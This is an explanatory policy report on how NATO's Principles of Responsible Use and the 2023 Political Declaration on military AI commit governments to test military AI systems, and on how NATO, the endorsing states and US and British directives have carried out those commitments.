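# Testing commitments in NATO's AI principles and the 2023 Political Declaration on military AI

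## What are the two documents, and who has joined them?

NATO's Principles of Responsible Use (2021) and the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (2023) are public promises by governments about how their armed forces will develop and use artificial intelligence (AI). The NATO principles cover every NATO member. The Political Declaration is open to any country, and 58 had joined it by the end of 2024. Both include a promise to test military AI throughout its life.

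"Military AI" covers autonomous weapons, which once activated can select and attack targets without further human intervention, but also a great deal of software that isn't part of any weapon, including logistics software. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon policy adviser who helped to develop the Declaration, and Chris Jenks, a senior legal adviser to the US Army, went through it paragraph by paragraph in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). They read "military AI" as including programs that help commanders decide, programs that combine intelligence and surveillance data, and systems for payroll, accounting and promotions.

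Some military software helps commanders make decisions. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, describes how militaries use these "decision support systems" in targeting, planning and intelligence analysis, and points to reported uses in Gaza and Ukraine. Such a system does not fire weapons, but if it wrongly marks a civilian as a lawful target and an officer accepts the suggestion, the result may be the same as if a weapon had chosen the wrong target by itself.

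### Political commitments and treaties

Both documents are political commitments, not treaties. They are public promises between governments that nobody can enforce in law. A state that joins a treaty consents to be bound by it, usually after its parliament or head of state has ratified the text. If it breaks the treaty, it breaks international law, and the other parties can demand that it stop and make amends. A government can make a political commitment by announcement, without ratification, and a later government can drop it in the same way. A state that breaks one may lose some trust or be embarrassed, but other states have no legal claim against it.

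Steene and Jenks write that the Declaration neither changes the legal obligations of the states that endorse it nor adds new ones. NATO likewise states that its principles do not affect or supersede existing obligations. Existing law still applies, above all international humanitarian law, the rules on the conduct of war. Using AI does not make an otherwise unlawful attack lawful, whether or not the attacking state has endorsed either document.

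The choice of a non-binding form was deliberate and contested from the start. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the *American Journal of International Law*, places the Declaration in the context of a decade of talks on lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN arms treaty. A clear majority of states in those talks wanted a binding instrument, but the United States opposed one and preferred to restate how existing law applies. A non-binding text gives armed forces more flexibility. It also implies that existing law is adequate, which campaigners for a treaty deny. An official of Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign group, called the Declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years".

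### NATO's six principles

NATO adopted its principles in October 2021 as part of its first AI strategy, and published a summary of that strategy. The strategy aims, among other things, to speed up the adoption of AI and make allied systems work together, and restraint is not its main focus. NATO presents common principles partly as a way to help systems work together. If allies connect their systems, each has some interest in how the others built theirs.

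The first of the six principles, lawfulness, commits allies to developing and using AI in accordance with national and international law, including humanitarian law and human rights law where they apply. Responsibility and accountability requires appropriate judgment and care, with clear human responsibility. Explainability and traceability requires AI applications to be understandable to an appropriate degree and requires procedures for reviewing and validating them. The promise of testing and assurance comes under reliability, where assurance means the evidence and argument that justify confidence in a system. Governability means that people can interact with a system properly, detect unintended consequences and switch it off if it misbehaves. Bias mitigation calls for proactive steps to minimise unintended bias in applications and data sets.

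"Allies and NATO" commit to these principles together, and no member signs up separately. The commitment therefore covers the alliance's own bodies as well as its members, which numbered 30 in 2021 and now number 32 with Finland and Sweden. NATO describes the principles as a baseline and notes that some allies already had their own. In the United States, the Department of Defense had adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020 (responsibility, equity, traceability, reliability and governability), and the *American Journal of International Law* note finds NATO's six substantially similar.

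### The Political Declaration

The State Department unveiled the Declaration on 16 February 2023 in The Hague, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series of intergovernmental meetings that the Netherlands began. The Declaration is easy to confuse with the summit's own "call to action", a short, general statement that about sixty governments, including China, supported. The Declaration was an American document, and the United States still had to find partners for it.

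That took some time. The first version contained twelve practices, and by the end of October 2023 the State Department had not announced a single endorsing state. American officials revised the text to widen its appeal, dropping among other things a passage on nuclear command and control that, as Palayer and Bruun report, some governments took to legitimise nuclear weapons. The version of November 2023 has ten measures, lettered A to J. In the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* they run, in short, as follows. States should:

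- A. have their military organisations adopt and implement the principles;
- B. take steps, such as legal reviews, to keep the use of military AI within international law, and consider how AI could help to protect civilians;
- C. have senior officials oversee applications with high consequences, including weapons;
- D. act to minimise unintended bias;
- E. see that personnel exercise appropriate care;
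- F. make methods, data sources and documentation open to audit by their own defence personnel;
- G. train those who use or approve a system to understand its limits and not to trust it blindly;
- H. give each system explicit, well-defined uses and engineer it for them;
- I. subject systems to testing and assurance;
- J. build in safeguards against failure, such as the ability to deactivate a system.

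The Declaration strongly resembles NATO's six principles, so much of it was familiar to allies that had already accepted them. According to Steene and Jenks, measure D comes from the Pentagon's principle of equity and is very close to NATO's principle of bias mitigation. Measures H and I together cover the same subject as NATO's reliability principle. Oversight by senior officials and the training of users have no direct counterpart among the six.

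The ten measures are what states "should" do. A second, shorter list makes firmer promises, beginning "the endorsing States will". Endorsing states will implement the measures when they develop, deploy or use military AI. They will make their commitment public and release "appropriate information" about its implementation. They will also support other efforts towards responsible and lawful use, keep talking to each other, help refine or add to the measures, and promote them to the rest of the world.

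The promise to release information is important because it is the only one that would let outsiders see whether a state is doing what it endorsed. Measure F does not help them. Steene and Jenks explain that the audit is for a state's own defence establishment, and that nobody else needs to be able to understand or check the documentation. But the endorsing states did not define "appropriate", set a date or format for publication, or name a body to receive what they publish. A government that releases a single page about its national AI policy could argue that it has kept its promise, and it is hard to see on what grounds another state could disagree.

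### The endorsing states

Endorsements came quickly once the text had changed. On 1 November 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states had joined. Twelve days later the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), a press release with the same title as the Declaration, listed 46 states, including the United States. Newspapers that gave the figure as 45 were leaving out the United States. DefenseScoop's *US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new ‘responsible AI’ declaration* (2024) reports that Michael Horowitz, then a senior Pentagon official, put the number at 51 in January 2024. It had reached 54 when the endorsing states held their first plenary meeting in March, according to a law firm's summary, Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military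 Use of AI* (2024). Palayer and Bruun, citing the State Department's page, give 58 for the end of December 2024, the latest count available.

The latest available official list of names is in the press release of 13 November 2023. Of its 46 states, 30 belong to NATO today. The other sixteen are Armenia, Australia, Austria, Cyprus, Georgia, Ireland, Japan, Kosovo, Liberia, Libya, Malawi, Malta, Morocco, San Marino, Singapore and South Korea. Horowitz said the group was "not just the usual suspects", and the presence of Libya and Malawi supports that, although the core is clearly the United States and its allies. No Latin American or Caribbean state was on the list. The Dominican Republic joined later, and CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), a commentary from a Washington think tank, lists it among the new signatories. Bahrain presumably joined as well, since the endorsing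 states chose it to help chair their working groups.

Two NATO allies, Norway and Poland, are missing from the list, but this is weak evidence that they object to the Declaration. Twelve more states had joined by the end of 2024, and the total alone doesn't show whether either ally was among them. Their conduct elsewhere doesn't suggest an objection either. In May 2023 Poland joined the United States and five other countries in proposing draft articles on autonomous weapons that were based on existing law, which was the American approach. Norway and the United States were both among the sponsors of the draft resolution on military AI in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024). Whether or not they have joined the Declaration, both allies are committed to testing through NATO's reliability principle.

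### The states that stayed out

The November 2023 list does not include China, Russia, India, Israel, Brazil, Pakistan, South Africa or Ukraine. Israel has since joined. Horowitz acknowledged in January 2024 that neither China nor Russia was taking part. In the U.S. State Department's *Digital Press Briefing with Paul Dean* (2024), held that May, Dean said that the group "does not include China" but added that the United States was open to contributions from any country. For the other five countries, the list is the best evidence available, and it is three years old.

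Russia has explained its position at the greatest length. The organisers of the REAIM summits did not invite it to The Hague, and they excluded it from the second summit, in Seoul, because of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In June 2026 the Russian Federation (2026) set out its objections in a working paper for the United Nations. The paper mentions REAIM but not the Declaration, though its objections apply to both. Russia holds that meetings with limited membership are "of destructive nature", because a small group agrees on standards and then presents them to everyone else as ready-made. It wants to keep the subject in the UN's disarmament bodies, where all states can take part and decisions need consensus. It also rejects the idea of "responsible" use itself. Russia argues that the term has no agreed meaning in international law, and that nobody has settled who should judge whether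 a state's conduct is responsible, or by what criteria. In practice, it says, the concept would leave the countries that devised it free to act while restricting those they disapprove of.

The point about who judges has some merit, because each state that endorses the Declaration judges its own conduct. It is weaker coming from Russia, whose paper also leaves the forms of human control over military AI to each state. Russia objects to a standard written by the United States and its allies, rather than to testing itself. Its paper calls "reliability, explainability and traceability", which are nearly the names of two NATO principles, subjective and non-legal categories that have no place in the discussion. Yet a few pages later it lists greater reliability and "testing in real operational environment" among the ways of keeping a system under human control.

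China does not seem to have published an explanation for staying outside the Declaration. At least one online summary wrongly lists it as an endorser, probably because of confusion with the February 2023 call to action, which China did sign. At the summit that produced that call, China recommended working through the United Nations while the United States put forward its own framework, according to the South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*. In a later submission to the UN, its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), China took a similar position in general terms, saying that all parties should seek consensus through dialogue and build an "open, fair and efficient governance framework".

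Outside observers have explained China's position more bluntly. Wang's *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join* cites analysts who thought China was more interested in multilateral discussion than in agreeing to limit its military options. In Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, an analyst named Jin attributed China's refusal to sign the closing declaration of the 2026 REAIM summit to the vagueness of "responsible use" and the fear that such texts lock in Western states' technological lead. These explanations are compatible, and the second closely resembles what Russia says openly, but both are outsiders' guesses about China's motives.

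Neither Brazil nor Pakistan appears to have explained why it has not endorsed the Declaration. Both have pressed for binding law on autonomous weapons. Brazil proposed in 2018, with Austria and Chile, that states negotiate a legally binding instrument, and Pakistan put forward a proposal for one in March 2023. A government that wants a treaty might well fear that a voluntary text will replace it. But a preference for binding law cannot be the whole explanation, because Austria endorsed the Declaration and agreed to help chair its working groups.

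India also appears to have given no public reason, although its absence is consistent with its staying out of the call to action in The Hague and the document that 63 countries adopted at the Seoul summit in 2024. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) records that in the 2025 talks on autonomous weapons, India had reservations about the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", fearing it would be unclear whether this applied at every stage from design to use. That suggests a general wariness of open-ended standards, but Israel shared those reservations and was by then an endorsing state. South Africa and Ukraine have not stated a reason either, and Ukraine may simply have joined after November 2023.

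Israel is the clearest case of a state moving from one camp to the other. It too had stayed out of both REAIM texts, but in 2025 it told the United Nations that it had "recently endorsed" the Declaration and looked forward to joining future meetings. It did not say what had persuaded it. In the same submission it gave examples of practical measures that states should take, several of them nearly word for word from the Declaration: legal reviews, appropriate care by personnel, and oversight by senior officials. Testing is not among them, but since these were only examples, leaving it out does not suggest that Israel rejects measure I, which it accepted along with the other nine when it endorsed the Declaration.

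## What do the testing clauses require?

NATO's reliability principle and measure I of the Political Declaration both commit governments to test each military AI system for the uses they have defined for it, and to keep testing it throughout its life. Neither sets a standard the system must meet. The two clauses share most of their wording because both are based on a principle the US Department of Defense adopted in 2020.

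### The American original

The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, drafted the Pentagon's five principles in its *AI Principles* of October 2019. Mark Esper, then Secretary of Defense, adopted them the following February with some wording changes. The final text is in the Department of Defense press release *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*. The principle headed "Reliable" contains nearly everything that NATO and the State Department later wrote about testing.

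| | Defense Innovation Board, 2019 | Department of Defense, 2020 | NATO, 2021 | Political Declaration, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits of use | "explicit, well-defined domain of use" | "explicit, well-defined uses" | "explicit, well-defined use cases" | "explicit, well-defined uses" (measure H) |
| Qualities to test | safety, security, robustness | safety, security, effectiveness | safety, security, robustness | safety, security, effectiveness |
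| Kind of check | "tested and assured" | "testing and assurance" | "testing and assurance" | "appropriate and rigorous testing and assurance" |
| Period | entire life cycle | entire life cycle | entire life cycle | entire life cycle |
| Additions | none | none | NATO or national certification | safety of systems that keep learning |

NATO's "robustness" matches the Board's draft rather than the version the Pentagon adopted, though the match doesn't prove that NATO's drafters worked from the draft. The measures that support testing also draw on American principles. Measure F, on documentation, takes its list of things to audit from the Pentagon's principle of traceability, and measure J, on safeguards, follows its principle of governability. The United States was therefore asking other governments to accept what its own armed forces had already accepted. The Pentagon's tone has since changed.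 Its AI strategy of January 2026 promises "Hard-Nosed Realism" about responsible AI in place of "Utopian Idealism", as Defense One (2026) reported.

### The wording, phrase by phrase

A well-defined use shows testers which conditions to test in. "Recognising vehicles" and "recognising tanks and lorries by day, from a drone below 500 metres, over open farmland" are both uses, but only the second gives testers much detail about those conditions. Neither document specifies how narrow a definition must be. In their commentary on the Declaration, Steene and Jenks argue for precision because a vaguer use makes a system more likely to do something its makers did not intend and harder to test properly. The Defense Innovation Board conceded that for some systems, especially those that go on learning, defining the domain of use "can be incredibly difficult".

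Both clauses name safety and security without defining them. In ordinary engineering usage, a safe system does not cause unintended harm, and a secure one withstands deliberate interference. NATO's strategy partly clarifies "security" by linking the reliability principle to protecting AI from "interference, manipulation, or sabotage".

The third quality is robustness in the NATO principle and effectiveness in measure I of the Declaration. An effective system achieves its purpose, while a robust one keeps working when conditions get worse or an enemy tries to deceive it. The US Department of Defense's rules for autonomous weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), use "robust" in roughly this sense and require AI that is "resilient in real-world settings and against adversarial attacks and spoofing". A recognition program might be very effective on a clear day and useless in fog, or it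 might perform equally badly in all weather. Read literally, the NATO principle does not require allies to show that a system does its job well, and measure I does not require endorsing states to show that it works in fog. In practice the difference is small, because a program that fails in fog is not effective if its defined use includes fog, and the allies that have accepted both documents have promised to test for all four qualities anyway.

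"Testing and assurance" covers more than trials. Assurance for the recognition program would combine the test results with evidence about its training data, an analysis of what happens when it makes a mistake, and reasons for thinking that the test conditions resemble the battlefield. But the clauses only make systems "subject to" testing and assurance. A system can meet that requirement even if it does badly in its tests, and neither clause states what a government must do about a bad result. The Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons are stricter. Before the armed forces field many of these weapons, three senior officials must check the testing and give their approval, although the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

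Only the Declaration uses the words "appropriate and rigorous". Steene and Jenks explain that this wording allows for different degrees of risk, with more rigorous testing where failure would have more serious consequences. A payroll program needs testing, but less rigorous testing than a targeting aid. The Defense Innovation Board had gone further, suggesting that where nobody's life, well-being or property was at risk, "perhaps less or even no assurance is required". It also recommended that the Pentagon sort its uses of AI by risk. The Declaration doesn't sort them, so each government decides which of its systems are consequential.

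The "entire life cycle" runs from design to retirement, which rules out a single acceptance test followed by years of use without further testing. Lifelong testing is expensive, and the Board warned that it would make the cost of keeping a system in service harder to estimate. The Board also said the Pentagon would have to replace its practice of writing one master test plan for each system with something more flexible.

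Only NATO's principles add certification, through "established NATO and/or national certification procedures". The "and/or" lets an ally certify its own systems without involving the alliance. At least some of the requirements had not yet been written in 2021, despite the word "established", since the same strategy urges allies to develop security certification requirements for AI. NATO later tasked its Data and AI Review Board with turning the principles into standards.

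Unlike NATO's principles, the Declaration has a sentence on systems that learn or update themselves in service. States should ensure that the "critical safety features" of these systems "have not been degraded, through processes such as monitoring". The Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons, which took effect three weeks before the State Department unveiled the Declaration, contain almost the same phrase. But those rules require verification and further tests for changes made to a weapon after its initial operational testing. The Declaration mentions only monitoring, and only as an example, and it doesn't define "critical safety features".

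This sentence is the only part of the testing clause that changed between the two versions of the Declaration. *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, in Inside Unmanned Systems, reproduces the February 2023 list, which already contained measure H and the first sentence of measure I word for word. Under the February version, learning systems "should also be subject to a monitoring process". The November version made governments responsible for the result, with monitoring as one possible way to achieve it. Governments that take the new wording seriously would have to do more than monitor the system, but the wording is loose enough that a careless government could cite almost any process as compliance.

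### The clauses that support testing

Measure H supports testing by giving testers a target, and Measure F does so by giving them information. Unless testers know which data a system was trained on, they cannot tell whether a good result reflects real ability or a test that resembled the training data. For this reason, the Defense Innovation Board wanted developers to write down their assumptions about data, sensors and operating environment, and recommended "datasheets" recording each data set's origin and suitable uses.

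The November 2023 revision changed measure F in two ways. The February version called for "auditable" methods, data and documentation without specifying who should audit them. The November version also requires them to be transparent, which CNAS's commentary counts as a stronger commitment, but it restricts auditing to a state's own defence personnel. Even this restricted duty affects procurement. A defence ministry that buys software from a company has to obtain the records along with the product, because its own people cannot audit what the supplier keeps secret.

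Measure J deals with failures that testing did not prevent, and the November revision loosened it. In February, states were to engineer systems that people or machines could disengage or deactivate. In November, they were to adopt "appropriate safeguards", such as deactivation. Steene and Jenks apply the same sliding scale to this measure as to testing. Their example is a space rocket whose AI monitors the flight and destroys the rocket if something goes wrong, since it can react much faster than a person.

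NATO's strategy adds several commitments that support the reliability principle. NATO "will conduct appropriate risk and/or impact assessments" before it deploys AI, a commitment that covers the alliance's own deployments and does not mention those of its members. NATO test centres are to develop best practices for allies. Allies and NATO should develop methods of threat analysis and tailored security audits to "stress-test" the security of AI systems. In these audits, specialists look for weaknesses before an enemy finds them. The principle of explainability and traceability adds mechanisms for verification, which checks a system against its specification, and validation, which checks that it does what its users need.

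### A hypothetical example

Suppose an army buys software that marks military vehicles in drone video for a human operator, who decides what to do next. The army intends to use the software in daylight.

Measure H and the first sentence of NATO's reliability principle require the army to define that use by vehicle type, terrain, height and light. Within those limits, measure I calls for tests of safety (how often the software marks a civilian lorry as military), effectiveness (how many military vehicles it finds) and security (whether an outsider can tamper with it). Testing for NATO's "robustness" adds haze, camouflage and half-hidden vehicles, and the result goes through national or NATO certification. On Steene and Jenks's reading, the testing should be demanding because a wrong mark could contribute to an attack on civilians. Measure F lets the army's specialists examine the training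 images, and measure J lets the operator switch the software off if it starts to behave in unintended ways.

A few months later a unit starts flying at night with an infrared camera. The images now show heat instead of colour, so the daylight results are little help in predicting how well the software will work. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), a manual for testers, warns more generally that AI components lead to "unknown performance in untested scenarios". Kahn's *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use of AI* (2024) likewise warns that such systems can work flawlessly in tests and then falter in real conditions.

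NATO's governability principle applies directly to the night flights, because allies have promised that AI applications will be "used according to their intended functions". The unit should stop the flights, or the army should define night recognition as a new use and test the software for it. The Declaration supports the same conclusion less directly. Measure H does not expressly forbid uses outside the definition, but an army that allows night flights has in effect given the software a second use, which it should define under measure H and test under measure I. An audit under measure F would reveal that the training images contain no night scenes. A good safeguard under measure J would stop the software from marking anything when the picture is unlike those it learned from.

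The army then has a contractor retrain the software every week on the latest video. Each Monday the unit receives a version that nobody has tested, and last month's test results apply to a version no longer in use. The life-cycle wording in both documents calls for new tests. Weekly retraining seems to count as "continuously updating", in which case measure I also requires the army to ensure that critical safety features still work, such as leaving doubtful vehicles unmarked. The army could monitor how often operators correct the software, but that would reveal a fault only after the faulty version was in use. Testing each version before release is safer. The Pentagon's rules would require tests after such changes if the software were part of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. Measure F now requires records of each week's data, and a sensible safeguard under measure J would be the ability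 to return to the previous version. NATO's principles have no separate sentence on learning systems, so they rely on the life-cycle wording to cover retraining.

### How many tests are enough?

If the army runs 300 daylight trials and the software makes no mistakes, this does not show that it never fails. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly reject any value of *p* that would make that result less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for *p* gives an upper limit of approximately 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. At 95% confidence, 300 trials without failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 1%, and 3,000 support a rate below about 0.1%.

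Medical researchers use this rule for side effects that did not occur in a drug trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* both give the rule and warn that finding no cases does not mean there is no risk.

If the army's software examines 2,000 vehicles a day, a 1% failure rate means 20 mistakes a day, and a 0.1% rate means two. One failure in the 300 trials would raise the upper limit on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%. The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. Three hundred frames of the same lorry on the same road are closer to one trial than to 300. If the army retrains the software every week, it cannot simply add up the trials of the year's 52 versions. To support a failure rate below 0.1% for every version, it would need about 3,000 successful trials each week.

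Neither NATO's principle nor the Declaration sets an acceptable failure rate, a number of trials or a level of confidence. An army that ran 30 trials and one that ran 3,000 could both report that they had tested their software within its defined use. Documents that cover everything from payroll to weapons could hardly set one failure rate for all systems, but they could have required each government to choose a rate for each system before testing it, and they don't. The Defense Innovation Board had recommended that the Pentagon work out benchmarks for reliability, and under the Department of Defense's rules for autonomous weapons, a senior official must oversee the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". National rules can therefore supply these numbers, though neither international text requires governments to write such rules. Critics who find the commitments too vague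 to matter can point to this omission.

### Models with no single use

Both clauses rest on the assumption that someone can list a system's uses. That is reasonable for vehicle recognition, but much less so for a large language model, a program that produces text in response to written requests. The same model can summarise intelligence, translate an intercepted message, write computer code or compare plans for an attack. Armed forces want these models. The January 2026 strategy includes a project to give Pentagon staff access to Grok and Google's Gemini on more secure networks, Defense One reported.

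NATO's revised AI strategy of 2024 acknowledges the change and distinguishes narrow AI, built for specific tasks, from "frontier or foundation AI models, which are multi-purpose". It says it is vital to use the new technologies, where applicable, "as soon as possible", and sets out plans for testing across the alliance. But it repeats the names of the six principles unchanged and does not explain how a multi-purpose model can have explicit, well-defined use cases.

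One solution is to define the use of each application and leave the underlying model without a defined use. This fits the wording of NATO's reliability principle, which refers to "AI applications". An army could build a tool that only summarises maintenance reports, test it for that, and separately test any other tool built on the same model. This works as long as the tool confines its users to that task. If it gives them an open chat window, an officer could also ask it for advice about targets. As with the night flights, the system would then be used for something it wasn't tested for, but here without any change to the system itself.

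Alternatively, a government could define the use as "general staff assistance". This might satisfy the wording of measure H, but testers would have almost no idea which requests to try. Steene and Jenks warn against this sort of vague definition.

The amount of testing also grows quickly with the number of uses. If an army approved 40 uses for a model and wanted 3,000 trials of each, it would need 120,000 trials, and it would have to repeat them whenever the supplier replaced the model. For many of these uses, it would also be hard to define a failure. Whether a vehicle is a tank has a definite answer, but experienced officers may disagree about whether a summary left out something important or whether a plan was sound. The Defense Innovation Board noted in 2019 that for some predictive decision aids there may be "no ground truth available", meaning no known right answer to compare with the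 output. In such cases, the army would have to agree on what counts as a mistake before it could use the rule of three.

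## What has been done to carry out the commitments?

NATO has set up a review board and planned a network of test centres. The states that endorsed the Political Declaration held one full meeting and formed three working groups, but their joint work stopped in 2025. Most of the detailed requirements come from national rules, such as the US directive on autonomous weapons and the British one on dependable AI. Since 2025 the US government has ordered faster adoption of military AI and new work on testing, but it has also shrunk the office that checks the tests.

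### NATO's Data and AI Review Board

NATO set up the Data and AI Review Board in October 2022 to turn the six principles into tools that project teams can use. Each member state nominates one representative, who may come from government, a university, a company or civil society. NATO asked the Board to write toolkits, guide the alliance's own bodies and share good practice with allies. It also told the Board not to raise "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly.

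Within NATO's commands and agencies, the people in charge of an AI project periodically assess whether it follows the principles. They know the project best but also have an interest in its going ahead, and the functions NATO lists for the Board do not include independently checking these assessments.

The Board's most important product was to be a certification standard that NATO's own bodies would have to follow. NATO describes it as a "process standard". Such standards usually specify the steps a team must take and record, but not how well the system must perform. For the vehicle-recognition software in the earlier example, the standard might require a written definition of use, a test plan and a record of the results. A program that missed one vehicle in a hundred and a program that missed one in ten could both meet it if their teams followed the steps. The standard would therefore make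 testing more orderly, but it would not set a failure rate, which the reliability principle also lacks.

Allies "may choose" to use the Board's toolkits in their national work. An ally that does not use them breaks no NATO rule, because the reliability principle allows national certification as well as NATO certification.

The Board began work on the standard on 7 February 2023, and NATO (2023) announced it would be ready by the end of that year. The alliance's revised AI strategy, published in July 2024, does not mention a finished standard. There, NATO lists "standards, assessment templates, review processes" among the results it wants to achieve, and says it still has to develop a baseline recommendation on testing and certification. This suggests the Board missed its deadline, although it may have finished a version for internal use. It is unclear whether the Board has issued the standard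 since.

In 2025 NATO bought the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. The software combines intelligence and surveillance data and helps staff plan operations and find targets. NATO described the purchase as one of the fastest in its history, taking six months from stating the requirement to acquiring the system. The buyer was a NATO body, so the Board's procedures apply and the project's owners should periodically assess it against the principles. But the Board's task is to pass what it learns to allies, and its listed functions include no duty to publish assessments. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the procedure alone whether anyone tested Maven for NATO's intended uses or whether NATO relied on American experience with it.

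### The plan for shared test centres

In its 2024 strategy, NATO also promised "key elements" of an alliance-wide landscape for testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). It would draw on test centres affiliated with DIANA, NATO's accelerator for defence start-ups. According to the strategy, these centres must be able to determine whether an AI application is safe and follows the principles, and they can test it under varied technical and operational conditions.

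A shared network would help smaller allies most, since few can afford their own specialised laboratories and testers. It could also save allies from repeating each other's work, though only where they use a system in the same way.

The plan was at an early stage in 2024. NATO wrote that it first had to understand which testing services existed, how mature they were and where to find skilled testers. The strategy gives no schedule or completion date, and it does not specify how many centres there should be or which tests they should be able to perform.

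### The Declaration's working groups

The endorsing states held their first plenary in March 2024, outside Washington. Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* reports that more than 150 delegates from 60 countries attended the two-day meeting. Forty-six of the countries had endorsed the Declaration, and the other 14 came as observers. Madeline Mortelmans, then a senior Pentagon official, said the aim was to make sure the Declaration was "not just a piece of paper".

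The delegates divided nine of the ten measures among three working groups, which were to report to a second plenary in 2025:

| Working group | Leaders | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance | United States and Bahrain | defined uses, testing, safeguards (measures H to J) |
| Accountability | Canada and Portugal | appropriate care, documentation, training (measures E to G) |
| Oversight | Austria | legal reviews, senior officials, unintended bias (measures B to D) |

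The assurance group had the most technical task. Mortelmans said the United States chose it because the Pentagon had a "comparative advantage" there, and much of the plenary dealt with the Pentagon's methods. Matthew Kuan Johnson, chief architect of the Pentagon's online Responsible AI Toolkit, demonstrated it to the delegates. He said afterwards that governments had to get from principles to "processes, benchmarks, test, evaluation, metrics". Measure I leaves these out, so the assurance group was the obvious place to agree on them.

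The Political Declaration's follow-up process lasted less than a year. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, an analysis from early 2026, reports that it stopped when the US administration changed in 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), updated in March, still gives the November 2024 figure of 58 endorsing states, which also suggests that the process stopped.

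The governments met behind closed doors, so the assurance group may have exchanged useful drafts that outsiders never saw. Those drafts would have helped the officials who attended, but they would not have given other endorsing states a common method to follow. Each endorsing state is still committed to testing, since that commitment never depended on meetings. But the states also promised to keep talking to each other and to help refine the measures, and with the process stopped they have no joint forum of their own for doing so.

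### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, are much more specific than either international text. The first version dates from 2012, so the rules did not result from the Declaration, but they show what a government can require of its own forces.

According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), each weapon must go through "rigorous" verification and validation of its hardware and software, followed by realistic tests during development and under operational conditions. The results must give sufficient confidence on three points:

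- The weapon works as expected in realistic surroundings against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures.
- It completes an attack within the time, area and other limits that the commander intended. If it cannot, it breaks off the attack or asks the operator for further input.
- It is robust enough to keep both the likelihood and the consequences of failure to a minimum.

The second requirement has no direct equivalent in measure I. Testers have to examine what a weapon does when it cannot carry out its task, as well as how often it succeeds. For example, a drone that finds no target in its assigned area should not search outside that area.

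The directive also divides responsibility for testing. The military services carry out the tests, however they bought the weapon. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees standards and measurements for development tests. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office is separate from the services, oversees standards for realistic trials, approves the test plans of major programmes and judges whether weapons under the office's oversight have met the standards. After a weapon enters service, these officials and the services must watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more tests. This is more specific than the "life cycle" wording in the international texts because it names who must decide when an old result no longer applies.

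Some autonomous weapons need senior approval before formal development begins and again before the armed forces field them. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, mission, targets or operating environment can require a new review. The directive exempts several groups of weapons from senior review, but not from the duty to test. These include semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected, and certain supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks.

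The directive's main limitation is that it applies only to weapons. It excludes unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities and any AI that is not part of a weapon system. It would not cover the vehicle-recognition software in the earlier example if the software only advised a human operator, or a large language model that drafts plans of attack, although Measure I covers both.

Human Rights Watch (2023) also questioned how firmly the directive binds the Pentagon, pointing out that the current version replaces "shall", which indicates a legal obligation, with "will". A Pentagon official answered that the department had only followed its style guide. The change probably matters little, because with either word the directive is an internal order that staff have to obey but the department's leaders can rewrite.

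Outsiders know little about how the reviews work. In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed a senior review, and DefenseScoop (2023) found the department unwilling to discuss later reviews. Congress has since added legally binding duties. The Congressional Research Service lists three: the Pentagon must notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, report to them every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and notify Congress when it waives a review. Legislators can therefore ask about a specific weapon or waiver even if it is never made public.

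### Britain's directive on dependable AI

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, is an internal directive that covers AI across defence, not only in weapons. According to its cover note, the ministry aims to adopt AI "at pace" and to assure its staff, Parliament and the public that it is doing so safely and responsibly. The ministry published the first part, which contains the directive, but restricted the second part, a toolkit for assessing ethical risks, to itself and its partners.

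The directive's effect on testing is clearest in what the ministry expects from suppliers. The law firm Burges Salmon describes a guide that helps suppliers meet the directive's sections on assurance. The guide presents assurance as a cycle that continues through deployment and monitoring, and it sets out what evidence a project needs and which officials a team should refer problems to. Suppliers have to provide evidence about the whole system as well as scores for the AI model inside it. A model may recognise vehicles well in a laboratory and still fail in service because the camera shakes, the data link drops frames or the screen makes a doubtful result look certain.

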